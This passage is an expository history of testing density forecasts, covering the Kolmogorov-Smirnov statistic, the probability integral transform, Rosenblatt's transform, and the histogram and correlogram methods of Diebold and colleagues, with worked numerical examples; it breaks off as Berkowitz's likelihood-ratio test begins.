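# The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for density forecasts

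## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the uniform transform (1933-1984)

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a specified probability distribution. Andrey Kolmogorov published the theory in an Italian actuarial journal in 1933, and Nikolai Smirnov added to it in 1939 and 1948. Both wrote about a sample from one fixed distribution. Forecasters later used the test to check density forecasts.

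A density forecast, also called a predictive distribution, gives a full probability distribution for a future quantity, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. Central banks publish density forecasts of inflation and output growth as fan charts, in which shaded bands mark the percentiles of the forecast distribution over the coming quarters. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) lists temperature, wind speed, rainfall and the value of investment portfolios among the other quantities forecast this way.

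Checking a density forecast is harder than checking a point forecast. The error of a point forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, and these errors can be averaged over many periods. A density forecast is a whole curve, but there is only one realised value (the observed outcome) to compare it with. In the setup used by Gneiting and colleagues, nature and the forecaster each pick a distribution in every period, and the realised value is a single random draw from nature's distribution, which nobody observes.

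Suppose a forecaster issues a normal distribution for inflation with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1, and inflation turns out to be 4.1 percent. Under the forecast, the probability of a figure that high or higher was about 1.8 percent. We cannot tell from one outcome whether the forecast was wrong or something unlikely happened. *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2016) gives a real example, with fan charts from a standard macroeconomic model as of the last quarter of 2000, covering the next four quarters. The US federal funds rate then fell outside every decile of its forecast at all horizons except the first.

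The centre of a density forecast moves with the news and its spread grows in turbulent periods, so there is only one outcome to compare with each distribution. If the distribution never changed, a forecaster could compare a histogram of, say, 200 outcomes with the forecast curve.

Forecasts of quantities with different units can still be pooled by checking whether each true value lies above or below its forecast median. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who states medians for unrelated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, and then learns that 80 percent of the true values lie above those medians. If the medians were right and the quantities independent, the number of values above them would follow a binomial distribution with probability one half. For 100 quantities, the chance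 of 80 or more is below one in a billion. The probability integral transform, developed in the rest of this section, extends this comparison to every percentile at once.

### The statistic and its critical values

Start with the case that Kolmogorov and Smirnov studied: n independent observations and one hypothesised distribution. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of that distribution, F(x), is the probability that the quantity is at or below x. The empirical CDF, S(x), is the share of the observations at or below x. Drawn on a graph, S is a staircase that starts at 0, climbs by 1/n at each observation and reaches 1 at the largest. The KS statistic is the largest vertical distance between the staircase and the curve:

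D = max over x of |S(x) − F(x)|

The empirical distribution function is flat between observations while F rises, so the largest gap between the two always occurs at an observation, either just before the step or at its top. With the n observations in increasing order, the largest gap is therefore the largest absolute difference between F at the i-th observation and either i/n or (i − 1)/n.

Some gap will appear even when F is correct, because a finite sample never matches its distribution exactly. The analyst therefore rejects the null hypothesis, that the observations come from F, only when the gap exceeds a critical value. The size of the test is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and the power is the probability of rejecting one that is false. The analyst chooses the size, usually 5 percent, and the critical value follows from the distribution of D under the null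 hypothesis. The power then depends on the number of observations and on how wrong F is.

Kolmogorov derived that distribution for large samples. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so he multiplied it by √n and found the limit as n grows:

Pr(√n · D ≤ x) → 1 − 2(e^(−2x²) − e^(−8x²) + e^(−18x²) − …)

Only the first exponential matters at the usual test sizes. Setting 2e^(−2x²) equal to 0.05 gives x = 1.36. Smirnov's *Table for Estimating the Goodness of Fit of Empirical Distributions* (1948) tabulated the limit, and practitioners took from it the values 1.22 for a size of 10 percent, 1.36 for 5 percent and 1.63 for 1 percent. For a sample of 100, the 5 percent critical value is 1.36/√100, or 0.136.

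The limiting distribution gives critical values that are too large in small samples. For ten observations, its 5 percent critical value is 1.36/√10 = 0.430, while the exact value is 0.409. Massey (1951), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, gave a table for samples of up to 35 and used Smirnov's values for larger ones. His value for ten observations is 0.410, which is within the error of four units in the last digit that he allowed for. Exact values are now easy to compute. Facchinetti (2009), for example, obtained them by solving a system of linear equations.

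Massey also showed how to run the test by eye. The user plots F with two more curves at the critical distance above and below it, and rejects F if the empirical CDF leaves the band anywhere. In his example, Massey compared 511 observations from a sampling experiment with a normal distribution. The largest gap was 0.024, below the critical value of 0.060, so he accepted the normal distribution. The same band, centred on the empirical CDF instead of on F, gives confidence limits for an unknown distribution. Massey calculated that estimating a whole CDF to within 2 percentage points with 99 percent confidence requires 6,643 observations.

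### Why one table serves every distribution

Massey's table lists critical values by significance level and sample size. The same values apply to any continuous hypothesized distribution F, whether it is normal, exponential, or skewed with two peaks, because a continuous random variable put through its own CDF is always uniform on [0, 1].

Let Y have the continuous CDF F, and let U = F(Y). Take any number u between 0 and 1. Because F is continuous and never falls, there is a largest value q at which F(q) = u. Then U is at or below u exactly when Y is at or below q, so

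Pr(U ≤ u) = Pr(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = u

The probability that F(Y) is at or below u equals u for every u between 0 and 1, so F(Y) is uniform on that interval, whatever F is. F(Y) is the percentile at which Y falls in its own distribution, so one outcome in ten falls in the bottom tenth, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on. F must be continuous because a discrete distribution jumps over some values of u, and no q satisfies F(q) = u for those values.

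Now apply F to every observation in the sample. The transform keeps the observations in order, so the share of them at or below x is the same as the share of transformed values at or below r = F(x). Writing G(r) for that second share, the KS statistic becomes

D = max over r of |G(r) − r|

The transform removes F from the statistic, leaving the largest gap between the empirical CDF of n uniform draws and the 45-degree line. The distribution of this gap depends only on n, so statisticians call the test distribution-free. This property holds when the analyst fixes F in advance, including its parameters, but fails when the analyst estimates the parameters from the same data.

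The test's power depends on how F is wrong, but Massey found a lower bound for it. Let Δ be the largest gap between the true CDF and F. At the point where this gap occurs, the empirical CDF is centred on the true CDF with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), and the test rejects if the empirical CDF there is more than the critical value d from F. When Δ exceeds d, the power is therefore at least about Φ(2√n(Δ − d)), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. With 400 observations, a true gap of 0.10 and a size of 1 percent, the bound is 0.77. When Δ equals d the bound is one half, so 47 observations give at least about an even chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 at the 5 percent level. Massey called the bound poor and expected the actual power to be much larger.

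He used the bound to compare the test with its main competitor, the chi-square test, which sorts observations into classes and compares the count in each with the expected count. At the 5 percent level with 200 observations, the chi-square test had a 50 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.16, while the KS test had the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.096. With 1,000 observations, the gaps were 0.083 and 0.043. Massey attributed part of the advantage to the information lost by grouping. The comparison favours the KS test because it measures how wrong a distribution is by the largest gap between CDFs, which is the quantity the KS statistic estimates. It also uses the least favourable alternative for the chi-square test at each distance.

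Two relatives of the KS statistic use the whole of the staircase instead of its worst point. The Cramér-von Mises statistic averages the squared gap:

W² = n × the integral from 0 to 1 of (G(r) − r)² dr

The Anderson-Darling statistic, A², has the same form, except that it divides the squared gap by r(1 − r) before averaging. The divisor accounts for how much the staircase varies by chance at each r, since the share of n uniform draws at or below r has variance r(1 − r)/n. With 100 draws, the standard deviation of that share is 0.05 at the median and 0.01 at the first percentile. The KS band extends 0.136 on either side at both points, so a surplus of extreme outcomes has to be very large to cross it near the ends. Dividing by r(1 − r) gives small gaps in the tails more weight. Both statistics are distribution-free for the same reason that D is.

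### Different forecasts on one scale

So far every observation has shared one distribution. The proof that F(Y) is uniform never used that. Let the forecast for period t have the continuous CDF F_t, let the realised value be y_t, and compute

z_t = F_t(y_t)

This number, the PIT (probability integral transform) value z_t, is the percentile of the outcome in the forecast made for it. If the forecast for period t is correct, z_t is uniform, whether the forecast is narrow, as in a calm period, or wide, as in a turbulent one. PIT values from different forecast distributions can therefore be treated as a single sample and compared with the uniform distribution. The KS statistic for a run of density forecasts is the largest gap between the empirical CDF of the PIT values and the 45-degree line. When the PIT values are uniform, the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that forecast probabilities agree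 with observed frequencies.

The KS critical values also require independent draws, and it takes a further step to see why successive PIT values should be independent when the outcomes themselves plainly are not. Inflation this quarter resembles inflation last quarter. Rosenblatt (1952), in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, supplied the step while working on another problem. He wanted to test whether a sample of vectors, each with k components, came from a given joint distribution. The obvious extension of the KS statistic to several dimensions loses the property of being distribution-free. Rosenblatt's remedy was to transform the components one at a time:

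z₁ = Pr(X₁ ≤ x₁)

z₂ = Pr(X₂ ≤ x₂, given X₁ = x₁)

and so on up to z_k, which conditions on all the components before it. The joint density of the vector is the product of these conditional densities, so a change of variables turns the probability that every Z_i lies at or below a chosen z_i into the plain product z₁ × z₂ × … × z_k. A joint probability that factors in this way belongs to independent uniform quantities. The components of the original vector may depend on one another in any manner, and the transformed ones will not.

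For example, suppose two normal variables each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and the first turns out to be 1. Conditional on that value, the second is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.87. If the second turns out to be 0.5, it equals its conditional median, so z₂ is 0.5. Without conditioning on the first variable, 0.5 would be at the 69th percentile and would look like a high draw, even though it is the expected value given the first.

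If the components are the values of one series in successive periods, each conditional distribution is a one-period-ahead forecast given the past. Rosenblatt considered many vectors, whereas a forecaster has only one, with an entry for each period forecast. That vector still yields as many independent uniform numbers as it has entries. Because the periods have a fixed order, the forecaster also avoids a problem that Rosenblatt raised. An experimenter can arrange k variables in k! different orders, each with its own transformation, and might try them all and report the most welcome result.

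Rosenblatt's argument starts from a known joint distribution, which many forecasters don't have. A meteorologist can issue a distribution for tomorrow's temperature each evening without having any view of what she would forecast next Tuesday if Monday turned out cold. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) set out an approach that doesn't require a joint distribution. He called it prequential, a word that joins "probabilistic" or "predictive" to "sequential". A statistician judges any method by using it to issue one-step-ahead forecasts, each before its outcome is known, and comparing the sequence of forecasts with the sequence of outcomes.

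In his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid states the central rule of the approach, which is that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts the system actually delivered for the outcomes that occurred. The theory behind the system is irrelevant, and so is how it might have behaved had other things happened. The rule therefore allows us to assess forecasts that have no explicit model behind them, including those that central banks put together from several models and a good deal of judgement.

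A test could easily break the rule. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, constructed an example with two forecasters. Both believe that the first value is normal with mean 0 and variance 4/3. After that, the first forecaster believes that each value is normal with a mean equal to half the previous value and standard deviation 1, while the second believes that the values are independent and normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If every outcome equals 4, the two issue identical forecasts in every period, because half of 4 is 2. But a test of how surprising the latest value is under each forecaster's full model gives a probability of 0.00027 for the first and 0.023 for the second. The results differ only because the two would have issued different forecasts if the earlier outcomes had been different.

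PIT values avoid this because they use only the issued forecast and the outcome. Both forecasters in the example get 0.977 for every period after the first, so any test on those numbers gives the same result for both. Dawid and Vovk also prove that if the forecasts are the correct conditional distributions, the PIT values are independent and uniform whatever the joint distribution, so the tester can apply the KS test without knowing it. Kolmogorov's table holds for every shape of forecast, and Dawid's approach extends it to every way of producing them. Gneiting and colleagues describe uniformity as a necessary condition for correct forecasts, so a tester who finds it violated can reject them.

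### Ten forecasts worked through

The table lists ten normal density forecasts with different means and spreads, ordered by PIT value rather than date. The standardised error is the realised value minus the forecast mean, divided by the forecast standard deviation. For a normal forecast, the PIT value is Φ of that error. The last two columns compare each PIT value with the height of the empirical distribution function just before and just after its step at that value.

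| Forecast mean | Forecast standard deviation | Realised value | Standardised error | PIT value | Gap before the step | Gap at the top of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.96 | −0.52 | 0.302 | 0.202 | 0.102 |
| −1.0 | 4.0 | −2.00 | −0.25 | 0.401 | 0.201 | 0.101 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 10.0 | 3.0 | 10.39 | 0.13 | 0.552 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
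| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.652 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.34 | 0.67 | 0.749 | 0.149 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.92 | 1.28 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.60 | 1.64 | 0.949 | 0.049 | −0.051 |

The realised values run from −2 to 10.39 and are hard to compare directly, but their PIT values are comparable. The largest gap between the empirical distribution of the PIT values and the uniform distribution is 0.202, just before the second step at 0.302. Only one of the ten PIT values lies below that point, and about three would be expected if they were uniform. The 5 percent critical value for ten observations is 0.409, so the test does not reject. It would not reject even at the 20 percent level, where the critical value in Massey's table is 0.322. The Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling tests do not reject at the 5 percent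 level either, with statistics of 0.13 and 0.75 against critical values of 0.46 and 2.49.

The test has little power with only ten forecasts. At that sample size, Massey's bound guarantees a 50% chance of rejection only if the largest gap between the true and forecast distribution functions is at least about 0.41. For normal forecasts, this corresponds to an error in the mean of more than one standard deviation.

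Suppose the same ten standardised errors each occurred ten times in a hundred forecasts. Real outcomes would not repeat so exactly, but the repetition keeps the empirical distribution function unchanged while the sample grows. The largest gap is still 0.202. Multiplied by √100, it becomes 2.02, far above the critical values of 1.36 at the 5 percent level and 1.63 at the 1 percent level. If the forecasts are correct, Kolmogorov's formula gives a probability of about 0.0006 for a gap at least this large. The forecasts are no worse than before, but the larger sample provides enough evidence to reject them.

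### Reading the staircase

The KS statistic reduces the staircase to one number, but the staircase shows more about what is wrong with the forecasts. The table below gives the share of PIT values at or below each of five points, in a very long run of normal forecasts, when the forecaster makes one error and gets everything else right.

| Fault in the forecasts | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Largest gap |
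|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean too low by half a standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation twice the true one | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation half the true one | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

When forecasts are too low, outcomes land at high percentiles, so few PIT values are small and the staircase runs below the 45-degree line throughout. When forecasts are too high, it runs above the line. When forecasts have the wrong spread, the staircase forms an S that crosses the line in the middle. If they are too wide, most outcomes fall near the centre of their forecast distributions, so the staircase is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, below the line on the left and above it on the right. Forecasts that are too narrow produce the reverse,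 with a steep climb at each end. In the table's last row, 26 percent of outcomes fall in the bottom tenth of their forecasts and 26 percent in the top tenth.

The KS test is also less sensitive to errors in spread than their size suggests. Doubling or halving the standard deviation is a large error, but it splits the discrepancy into two bulges on opposite sides of the line, and the statistic measures only one of them. By Massey's bound, it takes 72 forecasts to guarantee at least a 50 percent chance of detecting either error at the 5 percent level, compared with 48 for a mean that is off by half a standard deviation.

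The staircase of the ten forecasts lies below the line for most of its length and meets it near 0.8. If the forecasts were too low but had the right width, the staircase would stay below the line in the upper part as well. Forecasts that are both too low and too wide fit better, because the excess width moves the transformed values of high outcomes away from 1 and raises the staircase on the right. The standardised errors are consistent with this, with an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.79, where correct forecasts would give values close to 0 and 1.

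## Graphs instead of a single test: Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1996-1999)

Bank regulation gave economists a practical reason to check density forecasts in the 1990s. Lopez's *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* describes a rule that let US banks, from 1998, use their own models to set the capital they held against trading losses. These models forecast the whole distribution of a portfolio's return, but regulators checked only one point, the value at risk. This is the loss that a bank should exceed on one day in a hundred. A model passed if losses exceeded that figure on no more than four of the last 250 trading days.

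A model can get the first percentile right and the rest of the distribution wrong. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (1998), Diebold, Gunther and Tay proposed using PIT values to check the whole distribution. Existing methods tested forecast intervals at one level at a time, for instance whether 90 percent of outcomes fall inside the 90 percent intervals. A correct density forecast gives correct intervals at every level.

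### Two wrong forecasts have no agreed ranking

Diebold, Gunther and Tay showed that when two forecasts are both wrong, no ranking of them will suit all users. In their setup, each user has a loss function L(a, y), which gives the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. The user treats the forecast as true and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The forecast's value to that user depends on the expected loss of the chosen action under the true distribution.

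In their example the true distribution is N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two forecasts are N(0,2) and N(1,1). One user predicts y, choosing an action a and losing (y − a)², so the best action is the forecast mean of y. Another predicts y² and loses (y² − a)², so the best action is the forecast mean of y². Under the true distribution y² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the second user's average loss is 2 + (a − 1)².

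| Forecast | Action when predicting y | Expected loss | Action when predicting y² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, N(0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| N(0,2), with 2 as the standard deviation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| N(1,1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The user predicting y prefers N(0,2), which has the right mean, and the user predicting y² prefers N(1,1). The example works only if the 2 in N(0,2) is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, as the notation usually implies, the user predicting y² predicts 2 under both forecasts and is indifferent. The two users disagree for any variance above 2, so the general claim still holds.

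The true density is the exception. The action it recommends has the lowest expected loss under the true distribution, so no user can do better with another forecast. Diebold, Gunther and Tay concluded that an evaluator who doesn't know the users' loss functions should check whether the forecasts equal the true densities. A rejection means that some user could do better, but not necessarily that every user could. In the table, a forecast with twice the right standard deviation doesn't increase the loss of the user predicting y.

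Which density is "true" also depends on what the forecaster knew. Diebold, Gunther and Tay noted in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (1997), the working paper behind the article, that every user weakly prefers a correct forecast to another correct forecast based on less information. Little can be concluded about which forecast users would prefer when each of two forecasters knows something the other doesn't.

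### The theorem

Rosenblatt's argument already implied that correct one-step-ahead forecasts give independent uniform PIT values. Diebold, Gunther and Tay proved it by a change of variables, which also gives the distribution of the PIT values when the forecasts are wrong.

Take one period. Let f be the true density of the outcome given the past, p the forecast density and P the forecast CDF, so that z = P(y). The density of z is the density of y at the matching point, multiplied by the rate at which y changes with z. Since z rises with y at the rate p(y), that rate is 1/p(y), and

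q(z) = f(y) / p(y), where y is the outcome at which P(y) = z

The density of the PIT values is the ratio of the true density to the forecast density. Suppose the truth is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecast is the same except that its standard deviation is 2. The ratio is 2 at the forecast median, so PIT values near 0.5 turn up twice as often as they would under a correct forecast. The ratio is about 0.005 at y = 4, where the PIT value is 0.977, so the histogram is almost empty there.

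Now take m periods. The joint density of the outcomes is the product of the conditional densities, f₁(y₁) × … × f_m(y_m). The change of variables multiplies this by the determinant of a matrix that holds the derivative of every outcome with respect to every PIT value. The outcome y_t depends on z_t, and also on earlier PIT values because earlier outcomes shape the forecast for period t, but it doesn't depend on later ones. Every entry on one side of the diagonal is therefore zero, and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, 1/p_t(y_t). Hence

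q(z₁, …, z_m) = [f₁(y₁)/p₁(y₁)] × … × [f_m(y_m)/p_m(y_m)]

If every forecast is correct, every ratio is 1, so the joint density is 1 for any combination of PIT values, as it is for m independent uniform variables. The proof requires the transformation to be smooth, with derivatives that are never zero, but the true density can change form over time.

### Why they set the KS test aside

The theorem reduces evaluation to a check that the PIT values are independent and uniform. The KS test is an obvious choice for this, and Diebold and colleagues mentioned it along with the Cramér-von Mises test. They expected such tests to be of little use on their own because the tests are "not constructive", meaning that a rejection doesn't show the forecaster what to fix. The PIT values may be uniform but dependent, independent but not uniform, or neither independent nor uniform. If they aren't uniform,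 the forecaster wants to know where the forecasts go wrong and by how much. If they are dependent, the forecasts may have missed movements in the mean, the variance or something subtler, and the dependence may be too weak to matter.

Dependence alone can cause a rejection. When PIT values come in runs, 200 of them hold less information than 200 independent draws, so their empirical CDF strays further from the 45-degree line and a test that uses Kolmogorov's critical values rejects too often.

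The KS test can also miss dependence, since shuffling the PIT values leaves the statistic unchanged. Kheifets (2018), in *Multivariate Specification Tests Based on a Dynamic Rosenblatt Transform*, pointed out that such a test has no power against many important faults, such as leaving out the effect of past values on the mean or variance. He built a KS statistic from neighbouring pairs. It takes the share of periods in which the PIT value is at or below r₁ and the one before it is at or below r₂, and finds the largest gap between that share and the product r₁ × r₂. This detects dependence between neighbours, and versions at longer lags help to locate it.

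### Histograms and correlograms

Diebold and colleagues replaced the single test with two kinds of graph. To check uniformity, they drew a histogram of the PIT values, which should be flat if the forecasts are correct. The number of PIT values in each bin is then binomial, which gives a 95 percent band for the height of each bar. With 4,000 PIT values and 20 bins, the expected count is 200 and the band runs from about 173 to 227.

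Diebold, Gunther and Tay checked independence with correlograms, which plot the correlation between a series and its own values one period earlier, two periods earlier and so on. They subtracted the mean from the PIT values and drew correlograms for the resulting series and for its second, third and fourth powers. Correlation in the series itself suggests that the forecasts have missed predictable movements in the mean. Correlation in the squares suggests missed movements in the variance, because PIT values far from one half then tend to follow others far from one half. Correlation in the third and fourth powers suggests missed movements in skewness and in the weight of the tails, respectively.

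They tried the graphs first on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They generated 8,000 returns from a t-GARCH model, a standard description of asset returns in which large movements cluster. The variance h in each period is

h_t = 0.01 + 0.13 × (previous return)² + 0.86 × h_{t−1}

A large return raises the variance, which then declines slowly. The shocks come from a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. The first 4,000 returns were used to estimate the models, and the last 4,000 to evaluate the forecasts.

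| Forecast issued | Histogram of PIT values | Correlograms |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) in every period | Hump in the middle and a peak at each end | Strong correlation in the squares and fourth powers |
| Estimated distribution of the first 4,000 returns, in every period | Almost flat | Strong correlation in the squares and fourth powers |
| GARCH with normal shocks | Closer to flat, with a slight hump and slight peaks | No sign of missed volatility |
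| GARCH with t shocks, the true form | No visible flaw | No visible flaw |

Diebold and colleagues called the hump and peaks together a "butterfly". The simulated returns have the same overall variance as N(0,1), but more of them are very small and more are extreme. GARCH with normal shocks tracks the variance well but still produces a faint butterfly because its tails are wrong. In the 1997 working paper's version of the experiment, the estimated coefficients on the previous squared return and the previous variance were 0.125 and 0.859, close to the true 0.13 and 0.86.

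The forecast that repeats the estimated distribution of past returns ignores all recent news and is wrong in almost every period, yet its histogram is almost flat. Suppose, for example, that returns are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on calm days and 1.5 on turbulent days, that the two kinds of day are equally common, and that the forecaster issues the average of the two distributions every day. The middle half of the forecast then contains 72 percent of returns on calm days and 28 percent on turbulent days, but exactly 50 percent over all days, as it should. The errors cancel in the same way in every bin, so the KS statistic is also close to zero in a long enough run. The fault shows up in the order of the PIT values, because calm days tend to follow calm days, and only the correlogram of squares uses that order.

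Diebold and colleagues evaluated forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares. They estimated the models on 4,133 days from July 1962 to the end of 1978, then kept the estimates fixed and forecast the next 4,298 days, to the end of 1995. The N(0,1) forecasts produced a butterfly-shaped histogram and strong correlation in the squares. A GARCH model with normal shocks, plus a term for the correlation between successive returns, removed the correlation but left a slight butterfly. Replacing the normal shocks with t shocks improved the histogram only slightly. The graphs showed two separate faults that a single rejection would not have distinguished, and showed that the volatility model mattered more than the choice of shocks.

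Diebold and colleagues deliberately ignored the error from estimating model parameters. They argued that many density forecasts, such as those from surveys, are not based on a model, and that samples of several thousand days make the error negligible. They conceded that small samples might need a correction.

### Bands for one bar at a time

When the forecasts are correct, each histogram bar has a 5 percent chance of falling outside its band. With 20 bars, the chance that at least one falls outside is roughly 64 percent, and with 40 bars it is about 87 percent. A reader who rejects the forecasts whenever a bar leaves its band will reject most correct forecasts. The KS band avoids this because Kolmogorov's critical value accounts for the whole empirical distribution function, so a correct forecast has a 5 percent chance of leaving the band anywhere.

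The simplest fix is to widen the histogram bands. If each of the 20 bars has a 0.25 percent chance of falling outside its band, the chance that any of them does is at most 5 percent. For 4,000 PIT values, each band then runs from about 158 to 242. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, worked out joint bands for the staircase instead. Its heights at neighbouring points are strongly related, so they calculated how far to widen the band at each point so that the whole curve stays inside with the chosen probability. Unlike the KS band, these bands narrow near 0 and 1. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) uses these bands and also plots the gap between the staircase and the 45-degree line, which makes small departures easier to see.

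All these bands assume independent PIT values, so a correlogram should come first. The bands are also wide in small samples. With the 250 trading days that bank regulators used, each bar of a 20-bar histogram should hold 12.5 values on average, and the band runs from about 6 to 19. A model that produces 50 percent more outcomes in its bottom 5 percent than it should would typically pass.

Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, objected that the graphs are qualitative and therefore unsuitable for formal testing. Diebold and colleagues had also suggested a formal real-time check, which raises an alarm when the running total of the PIT values drifts too far from half the number of periods. Berkowitz showed that this check misses fat tails, because if the forecasts and the true distribution are symmetric around the same mean, the PIT values average one half no matter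 how wrong the forecast tails are.

Cedomir Crnkovic and Jordan Drachman of J.P. Morgan arrived at the transform independently in 1996 and kept to formal tests. According to Lopez, they tested independence with one statistic and uniformity with another, the Kuiper statistic, which adds the largest gap above the 45-degree line to the largest gap below it. They preferred it to the KS statistic, which is most sensitive near the median. The Kuiper statistic is also good at detecting errors in spread, because it counts the bulges on both sides of the line. For forecasts with twice the true standard deviation, it tends to 0.32 as the sample grows, against 0.16 for the KS statistic, while its critical value at the 5 percent level is only 1.75/√n, against 1.36/√n.

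The method needs a lot of data. Lopez reported that Crnkovic and Drachman's results deteriorate seriously below 500 observations, and Berkowitz put the minimum at 1,000. In Lopez's simulations, which used 500 forecasts per run, the Kuiper test and the standard value-at-risk tests detected errors in the shape of the distribution more readily than errors in the pattern of volatility. This is consistent with the nearly flat histogram in the t-GARCH experiment.

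### Several variables and the order problem

A bank holds many assets, and its losses depend on how their prices move together. In *Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation And Calibration In Financial Risk Management* (1999), Diebold, Hahn and Tay extended the graphs to joint forecasts of several variables. They transformed the variables one at a time, as Rosenblatt had done. If the joint forecasts are correct, each resulting series of PIT values is independent and uniform, and so is the series formed by stacking them.

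Their working paper, *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration* (1998), applies the method to half-hourly exchange rates of the dollar against the German mark and the Japanese yen in 1996. The forecasts were jointly normal, with variances and covariance calculated as weighted averages of past values, a method J.P. Morgan had popularized. A decay factor sets how fast old data lose weight. At the usual value of 0.95, which gives the latest return a weight of 5 percent, the correlograms of squares showed correlation because the forecasts adjusted too slowly. A decay factor of 0.83, chosen on the first half of the year, removed nearly all of this correlation in the second half, but the histograms still showed that the normal shape was wrong.

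The formula for the density of PIT values then offered a repair. Rearranged, it becomes

f(y) = p(y) × q(P(y))

so the true density is the forecast density multiplied by the density of the PIT values. If 8 percent of past outcomes fell in the bottom 5 percent of their forecasts, the repaired forecast multiplies the probability of that region by 1.6. Diebold, Hahn and Tay estimated the correction on the first half of the year and applied it to the second, and the histograms became much flatter.

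The repair requires independent PIT values, since otherwise the right correction changes from period to period. The 1997 paper had warned that PIT values could be dependent even when the forecaster gets the variance exactly right but the shape wrong. The 1998 paper proved that this can't happen in a broad class of models that includes GARCH. If the outcome equals a mean plus a standard deviation times an independent shock, and the forecaster has the mean and standard deviation right, the PIT value depends only on the shock and is therefore independent across periods.

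With several variables, the results also depend on the order in which the variables are transformed. In the earlier example of two normal variables with a correlation of 0.5 and outcomes of 1 and 0.5, transforming the variable with outcome 1 first gives PIT values of 0.841 and 0.500, while transforming the other first gives 0.691 and 0.807. Diebold, Hahn and Tay saw the N! possible orders of N variables as a source of extra information. An analyst can check both orders for two currencies, but ten variables have more than 3.6 million orders.

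Dovern and Manner (2020), in *Order-invariant tests for proper calibration of multivariate density forecasts*, measured how much researchers could change test results by choosing which order of the variables to report, the kind of selective reporting that had worried Rosenblatt. They simulated correct forecasts and ran three established tests at the 5 percent level, always choosing the order with the highest test statistic. The tests rejected the correct forecasts about 10 percent of the time with two variables and more than half the time with six. A researcher who always chose the order with the lowest statistic would almost never reject them.

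Their remedy applies the inverse normal transform, which replaces each PIT value with the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution, and then adds up the squared quantiles within each period. When the joint forecast is normal, this sum doesn't depend on the order of the variables. In the example above, one order gives 1² + 0² = 1 and the other gives 0.5² + 0.866² = 1. For other forecasts, Dovern and Manner proposed two sums that never depend on the order. One includes every distinct conditional PIT value, which means 80 terms for five variables and more than ten million for twenty. The other includes only the PIT value of each variable given all the rest, so it has one term per variable.

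The terms in these sums depend on one another, so in general the sums have no standard distribution. The tester therefore draws many outcomes from the forecast, computes the sum for each, and records the share of simulated sums that fall below the actual one. If the forecast is correct, this share is uniformly distributed, which reduces the multivariate problem to checking a single series. Dovern and Manner did this with Neyman's smooth test, which measures departures from uniformity along four smooth curves, but a KS test would also work.

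They applied the tests to weekly returns on five national stock markets. For one model's forecasts for 2011 to 2014, the test on the stacked PIT values gave p-values from 0.001 to 0.817 across the 120 possible orders of the markets, so a researcher could have reported either a clear rejection or no rejection. The two order-invariant sums gave p-values of 0.88 and 0.21. In simulations with six variables and 200 forecasts, where the true correlations were 0.4 and the forecasts assumed 0.5, the order-invariant tests rejected 86 and 92 percent of the time, against 71 percent for the stacked test. Squaring discards the sign of each error, so the order-invariant tests should be weaker against forecasts that are consistently a little too low or too high, but the simulations did not include forecasts with that fault.

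## Likelihood-ratio tests and the low power of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (2001-2007)

A year of trading gives 250 daily outcomes, but a model that forecasts loan losses a year ahead gives only one outcome a year. Berkowitz (2001), in *Testing Density Forecasts, with Applications to Risk Management*, proposed a formal test for small samples and described it as powerful with as few as 100 outcomes. In the 1999 draft, he explained that the Kuiper statistic and related statistics need many more because they compare two whole functions, which takes many points, and then keep only the largest gap. He considered a maximum poorly suited to small samples.

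### Three restrictions on a normal series

The test begins by applying the inverse normal transform to each PIT value z_t:

w_t = Φ⁻¹(z_t)

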